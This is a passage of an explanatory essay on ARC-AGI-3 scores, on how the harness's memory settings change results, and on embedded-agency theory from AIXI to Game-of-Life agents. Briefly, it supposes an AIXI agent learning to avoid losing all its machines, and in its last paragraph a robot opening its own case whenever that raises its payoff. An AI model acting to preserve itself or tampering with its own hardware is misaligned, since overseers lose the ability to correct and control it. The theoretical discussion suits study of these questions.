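The Decoder reported a top score of 0.37% at launch, which ARC Prize later revised to 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and then Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for that model in September. Most recently, Faisal (2026) reports 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *ARC Prize 2026*.

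| Model | Released or tested in 2026 | ARC Prize's common harness | Harness with the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

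Not every recent model can do this. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles give the model all the examples at once. It scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, where it has to gather its own evidence by acting.

### What the model could remember

A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, collects its actions and determines what the model keeps between moves. A model's weights don't change during a game, so anything it learns about the game must be kept in its text or in some other stored state. The harness is part of the loop's F, and it controls how much of s(t−1) is available when x(t) arrives.

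OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, which is room for at most 42 full-sized pictures at one character per cell. Prediction trees of limited depth have the same problem on the ring with one lamp.

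OpenAI then changed two settings. One kept the reasoning, and the other replaced the deletion of old messages with "compaction", in which the model summarizes a long record and continues from the summary. In OpenAI's own test of its model on the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize has since reported results for two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning state and uses compaction. This changes what the automaton retains but leaves the games and their controls the same, so the harness isn't an adapter in the sense of code that translates a simulator's variables.

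For GPT-6 Astra, retention mattered more than the amount of thinking. With the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the reasoning effort requested. With the Provider Adapter harness, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with no reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Its best runs were also cheaper with this harness, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

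ARC Prize still considers the Standard harness a fair test because a future artificial general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. OpenAI replies that its models learn and work with retained reasoning, so a test without it measures them under conditions that customers don't use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who devised the ARC benchmarks, accepts general settings that every customer can use, but not harnesses designed for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. Since a harness is part of F, the two harnesses turn one set of weights into two automata, and each score is correct for the automaton it measures.

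The notes Astra carried forward amount to a small world model. It invented a shorthand for positions, rules and unfinished plans. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player was facing and that the player was carrying nothing. In another test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote code to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and then wrote a program that compared its predictions with what it observed. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

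### How new are the new games?

Some evidence supports Chollet's rule against custom harnesses. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a human-written harness scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness apparently contained a strategy for the first game that was useless in the second. This was an older model, and the same explanation can't apply to the later scores on the Standard harness, which is identical for all games.

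Companies might still have trained their models on similar puzzles. Claude Opus 5 came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it scored 43.4, about the same as two other leading models, and it improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor. Ning considers this consistent with training on the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the improvement to better reasoning. Both explanations may be right, and the evidence covers only Opus 5, not the stronger models that followed it.

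ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Its games have a narrow scope, deterministic rules and definite goals. The ring and the switch would fit this format easily, but it would not suit a world in which one input bit in ten flips at random, or one that keeps moving while the agent thinks.

The no-free-lunch results rule out an automaton that succeeds in every possible game with this interface, but ARC Prize's designers built their games on basic knowledge that people share, such as the idea of an object, and checked each one by having people solve it. A model trained on human writing and human games starts with built-in assumptions that suit such games. It can genuinely succeed in a game with unstated rules, but its success depends on the game's designer having made much the same assumptions.

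## What does the interface description take for granted?

The loop of inputs and outputs assumes that the world does not change while the automaton computes, as in the games in ARC-AGI-3, which do not change while a player thinks. The law T acts only after G has produced an output, however long F and G take to run. The loop also assumes that the input and output lists never change, that the world affects the automaton only through its inputs, and that the automaton runs on something outside the world. Each assumption fails for some real machines, and the proposed fixes keep different parts of the interface.

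### A world that doesn't wait

Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers call this kind of turn-taking "locally synchronous" in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*. Each machine stops while the other computes, and neither can measure how long the other took. The agent can't tell whether the world needed a second or a billion years to produce the latest input.

Suppose the ring with one lamp doesn't wait, and each output takes effect one tick late, so that it answers the previous input. The rule "stay if lit, step if dark" then works badly:

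| Tick | Cell | Input | Previous input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | lit | dark | step |
| 2 | 1 | dark | lit | stay |
| 3 | 1 | dark | dark | step |
| 4 | 2 | dark | dark | step |
| 5 | 3 | dark | dark | step |
| 6 | 0 | lit | dark | step |

The automaton is in the light one tick in five. It would do better to ignore its input and step on every tick, which would put it in the light one tick in four.

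Zimmermann and colleagues propose running the agent and its world on one clock. Each is a Moore machine, which has finitely many states and both reads and emits a symbol on every cycle. Each machine's output in one cycle is the other's input in the next. An agent may still spend many cycles on a hard calculation, but its last output keeps acting on the world in the meantime. The proposal keeps the inputs, outputs and internal state, and removes only the turn-taking.

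Speed also matters when the world does not wait for the agent. Zimmermann and colleagues distinguish adaptability (finding a better action for the same situation) from self-improvement (finding the same action sooner). Self-improvement has no benefit if the world waits. On the ring, an automaton that cannot compute faster can still use a counter to predict that it is about to enter cell 0 and prepare "stay" one tick early.

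### Sensors that change

Fixed lists of possible inputs and outputs poorly describe a machine that engineers will upgrade. Orseau and Ring point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that AIXI cannot predict, even in principle, that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code.

Csaky proposes equations in which the capacities of the sensors, actuators and computer vary over time. Part of each output acts on the world and part acts on these capacities, so an agent could use a step to improve its camera instead of moving. Csaky expects agents to improve their sensors and actuators until the effort outweighs the benefit, but he offers this as a hypothesis for later experiments.

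A designer can often add a sensor without new equations by reserving a place in the input list and sending 0 there until somebody installs it. The sensor's condition is then part of the world's state, and some candidate worlds can predict that the place will come into use. This doesn't work for a faster processor or new code, because these change how the machine computes F, or F itself, rather than its inputs.

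### A magnet in cell 2

The world can also change the automaton's memory without sending it an input. Suppose an automaton on the ring with one lamp has to reach cell 2. It keeps the usual count of steps since the light, moves until the count is 2 and then stays. In a second ring, a magnet in cell 2 resets the count to 0 before the automaton chooses its output. The automaton stops in cell 2 of the first ring but circles the second forever.

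These rings are interface-equivalent because any sequence of outputs produces the same inputs in both. The proof that equivalent worlds lead to the same behaviour relied on a policy π(y | h) that depends only on the history. With the magnet, the output also depends on how the world changed the memory, so the proof no longer applies.

One could move the count to the world's side of the boundary, into a notebook that the automaton writes in through its outputs and reads through its inputs. The magnet's effect on the count would then be an ordinary part of T, and the proof would hold for the larger interface. But the rule for reading the notebook also has to be stored somewhere, and another magnet could alter it.

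Orseau and Ring define a "space-embedded" agent whose entire program and memory the environment can read and modify directly. This makes separate channels for actions and observations unnecessary. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. A computer with unlimited power still runs each program from outside the environment.

If an environment can read an agent's code, it is easier to make the agent fail. For every agent, there is an environment that checks for its program and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent a reward of 1. Leike and Hutter's hostile environments could distinguish two policies only once they acted differently, but this one can distinguish two programs that always act alike.

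### When the world runs the automaton

Orseau and Ring's next step is to remove the outside computer. The environment itself computes a "space-time-embedded" agent, by the same laws as everything else. If πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t, the value of what has happened so far is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over πₜ.

Here ρ gives the probabilities of what the environment will do, u is a utility function and γₜ is the weight of step t. The designer chooses the π₁ with the highest value, subject to a limit on its length, and the environment determines what happens after that. The formula contains no inputs or outputs. It also needs no limit on computing time, because the environment determines how much computing takes place.

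Orseau and Ring illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which every cell is live or dead and its next state depends on its eight neighbours. The designer fills in a square of cells and scores 1 for every step that a chosen pattern inside it, the "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may destroy the heart, so a good square has to avoid them. Unlike the payoff function of a learning automaton, u need not be represented anywhere in the square. The heart may also drift away from its original cells, so the boundary between agent and environment can blur or disappear.

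The interface description assumes answers to questions about the agent's identity, boundary and death, which this framework can leave open. But the framework offers little guidance on how a good agent would work. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

### Alexei and Emmy

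Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the general critique through two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he observes only through a screen and affects only through a controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

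Emmy's size is a problem for Bayesian learning, which starts from a list of complete candidate worlds. Suppose an automaton on the ring has 100 bits of internal state. A complete description of its world includes the automaton, so it needs those 100 bits plus 2 more for the cell. Unless some regularity in the state shortens this 102-bit description, the automaton can't store even one correct candidate.

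Emmy's knowledge of herself causes a different problem. Suppose she can take either $5 or $10. If she is certain she will take the $5, then taking the $10 has probability zero, and calculating her expected payoff from it means dividing by zero. Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. With enough time, it proves that taking the $10 would earn nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because any statement about what follows from a choice the agent never makes is trivially true. This cannot happen in the interface description, because e(x | h, y) is defined for every output y, including those the automaton never emits.

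The interface description also treats the output as independent of everything else in the world at that moment. This assumption is false if the world contains a copy of the automaton. Suppose two copies play a game in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If each copy treats the other's move as fixed, defecting always scores higher, so both defect and get 1. A copy that instead treats its own choice as evidence about the other's expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

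*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds agents that reason in the second way. It keeps the channels for actions and inputs but drops the separation between the policy and the world. Its agents consider candidate "universes" that include the agent itself, and predict their own actions along with their inputs. This seems to conflict with the rule, drawn from the two-box example, that outputs are not evidence. In that example, the model's random draw had no connection with the prize's location, whereas both players' moves come from the same program. The main dispute between evidential and causal decision theory is whether such a connection should influence a choice. Under evidential decision theory it should, while under causal decision theory only what the choice brings about matters.

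Joint prediction also has a mathematical drawback. Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that predicts inputs and outputs as one sequence. In a world where every input repeats the last output, some sequences of outputs prevent its predictions from converging to the right answer. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem there. However, no computer program can generate these sequences, and they don't know whether the agent would ever emit one. They also prove that rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic world.

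They think more highly of "reflective" AIXI, which extends the list of candidate worlds to include machines as powerful as the agent. The list can therefore include the true world even when that world contains other agents of the same kind. Reflective AIXI still needs unlimited computing power.

Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* argues that AIXI's main fault is that it is "Cartesian", after René Descartes's view of mind and matter as separate substances, rather than that it is uncomputable. One symptom, which Bensinger calls immortalism, is that AIXI has no hypothesis in which destroying its hardware ends its experience. A reader replied in a comment that an AIXI agent running on several connected machines could learn from the loss of one that it can no longer observe or act there, and might then avoid losing them all. This is a fair reply for an agent with spare machines, but an agent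 with only one cannot learn this way, so its caution would have to come from its prior.

Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* suggests treating the link between inputs and world as a hypothesis that the agent can revise. Its example is an agent called Cai, a tile in a 3 × 3 grid that receives a colour for each of its four neighbours. Cai can explain an irregular series of colours by complicated laws for the tiles, or by simple laws and a quirk of its senses that makes grey tiles to the north look black. In the loop's notation, the second explanation keeps T simple by making O more complicated. If O could be arbitrarily complicated, any world would fit the data, even one consisting of a single apricot. The proposal keeps the inputs, but it also has the agent form hypotheses about which physical parts of the world carry out its computations.

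### Who draws the boundary?

If the automaton is part of the world, someone has to decide which part it is. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on such decisions. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition requires a prior choice, and that these choices together make up a "reference frame".

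For the boundary between agent and environment, they cite Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The source of an action depends on which variables an observer includes in a causal model. Goals are no easier to identify, since one could describe even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° as having the goal of keeping it at 20°. As for adaptation, a rule that maps each input to a fixed output behaves differently when the input changes, though the rule itself stays the same.

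The ring's counter shows how these choices interact. If the counter is inside the boundary, the automaton has memory and receives one bit, whereas if the counter is outside, the automaton has no memory and receives the bit and the count. The hardware and its movements are the same in both cases, but the automaton's environment is a partially observable process in the first and a Markov decision process in the second.

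Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples show only that several choices are plausible and can lead to different verdicts. They leave open the possibility that a frame might be better than its rivals if it gave better predictions. The objection weakens the interface description less than it weakens the idea of agency, because once someone has fixed a boundary that fits the world, the function e is no longer a matter of choice.

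Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, makes a related objection to claims about a program's performance. Let f₁ be a program, f₂ the interpreter that runs it and f₃ the reality in which it succeeds or fails. Performance is a property of f₃(f₂(f₁)), so nobody can determine it from f₁ alone. Bennett's main example is AIXI, whose optimality depends on the choice of universal machine. He calls the mistake of judging software on its own "computational dualism", because it treats software as Descartes treated the mind.

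Suppose someone reverses the output wire of an automaton that follows the rule "stay if lit, step if dark". Running the same program, the automaton now leaves the light as soon as it gets there and then stays in cell 1 forever. The interface description can count the wire as part of the world, as it does an adapter. But it can't count the hardware that computes F as part of the world without counting the automaton as part of the world too, so a claim about the automaton assumes that this hardware works.

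Bennett's alternative keeps inputs and outputs but discards the separate program. He describes inputs, correct outputs and policies as sets of facts about the environment, expressed in a finite vocabulary. He prefers the "weakest" policy that fits past examples, meaning the one that rules out the fewest possibilities, whereas AIXI would favor the shortest. He proves that this choice generalizes best if every task in the vocabulary is equally likely. He defends that condition as impartial because nothing in an environment favors one goal over another. The condition is still an assumption about which tasks will arise, and someone has to choose the vocabulary.

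### An automaton inside the Game of Life

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) start with a world that contains the automaton and then ask when an interface appears. Their world must be universal, meaning it can carry out any computation, and local, meaning each cell's next state depends on a limited neighbourhood under the same law everywhere. The Game of Life satisfies both requirements.

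An embedded automaton consists of three regions of such a world: input cells X, output cells Y and internal cells Θ. Suppose one step of the automaton takes k steps of the world. In that time, only cells within a certain distance of Θ can affect it. If those cells are exactly X, the new internal state depends only on the old internal state and the input, as F requires. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the automaton is then equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partially observable Markov decision process.

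The condition is demanding. In the Game of Life, influence travels at most one cell per step. If Θ is a square of 100 × 100 cells and k = 1, X must consist of the 404 cells just outside its edge. If the automaton needs 50 world steps for each of its own, every cell within 50 cells of the square can affect the result, so X grows to 30,000 cells. A slower automaton needs a wider input because influence travels farther during each of its steps.

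The world is always larger than the automaton. An automaton with 10 internal cells has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 internal states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself, so it can't produce a longer cycle of outputs. The number of internal states limits what the automaton can remember and compute, so the designer doesn't have to impose a separate limit. In a preliminary simulation with 500 small random environments, Zimmermann and colleagues measured how far the best of many random agents fell short in its worst environment. This loss decreased as they allowed the agents more states, though each additional state helped less.

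### Behaviour that only a learner can predict

Lewandowski and colleagues want a goal for which a limited automaton should never stop learning. They propose "interactivity", defined as

I = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

Behaviour here means the sequence of inputs and outputs, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces it. In the second term, the program may use the past. A thousand 0s have low interactivity because a short program can print them without using the past. A thousand coin tosses also have low interactivity, because the past doesn't help to predict them. Interactivity is high if the automaton repeats a random thousand-bit sequence it has just produced, because the future then takes about 1,000 bits to describe without the past and almost none with it.

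They argue that an automaton's capacity bounds its maximum interactivity from above and below, so more capacity allows more interactivity. The upper bound relies on the automaton generating its own behaviour. But behaviour includes inputs, and a world could send the same thousand random bits twice to an automaton that only copies them. That automaton would score about 1,000 on interactivity with hardly any internal state. So the bound seems safe only when the complexity comes from the automaton, not the world.

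Nobody can compute K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction error. The agent has a predictor of its future behaviour. They compare the errors of a frozen copy with those of a copy that keeps learning, and reward the policy for the difference:

I ≈ Σ (squared error of the frozen copy − squared error of the learning copy), summed over the coming steps.

The policy does well if its behaviour is unfamiliar but learnable. The score is zero if the predictor stops learning, and it falls if the policy stops changing, because the predictor can then catch up.

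Lewandowski and colleagues experimented with an agent that had no outside world and observed only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers. The predictor was linear, and the agent looked 10 steps ahead. They compared two kinds of policy network. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, which amounts to a single linear function. A deep ReLU network also replaces negative numbers with zero between layers, so it can represent non-linear functions.

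The linear policy sustained its interactivity, and its actions resembled a slowly changing wave. A fixed linear function could predict the wave over short stretches, but predicting it for longer required a function that kept learning. The ReLU policy's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. Widening the linear network helped slightly, and deepening it helped a lot.

This doesn't show that linear networks are better at continual learning in general. The networks had at most four layers, but training them over 10 steps meant adjusting the equivalent of 40 layers. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting instability could partly explain the ReLU network's failure. The linear predictor may also have given a linear policy an advantage. Because the experiment had no outside world, it tested the objective but not the claim about interfaces.

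### When the interface holds well enough

That claim is the best defence of the interface description. Under Lewandowski and colleagues' condition, the separation between automaton and world follows from the world's laws and the positions of the cells, so the automaton needn't be made of anything special. But every finite region of a local world has a boundary, even a block of empty cells, so the laws don't determine which region is the automaton. Someone still has to choose it, as Abel and colleagues would expect.

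Real machines usually meet the condition only approximately. A computer in the Game of Life might receive its data as gliders through one narrow port, but a stray glider could hit it from the side. Radiation can flip a bit in an ordinary computer's memory, so engineers add shielding and error correction to make this rare.

Suppose the chance of such interference is at most ε per step, whatever the automaton does. Over n steps, the chance of any interference is at most nε. If ε is one in a billion and n is a million, the interface description gives the probability of any event during the run to within 0.001. Its results about learning and payoff then remain good approximations, even though the automaton is made of the same material as the rest of the world.

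The calculation depends on the condition "whatever the automaton does". A chess program's moves have no effect on the memory that stores it, so ε stays small however well it learns to play. But a robot with a screwdriver can open its own case. If this increased its payoff, as forcing the light did on the ring, learning would make the interference more frequent, and no fixed ε would cover it.
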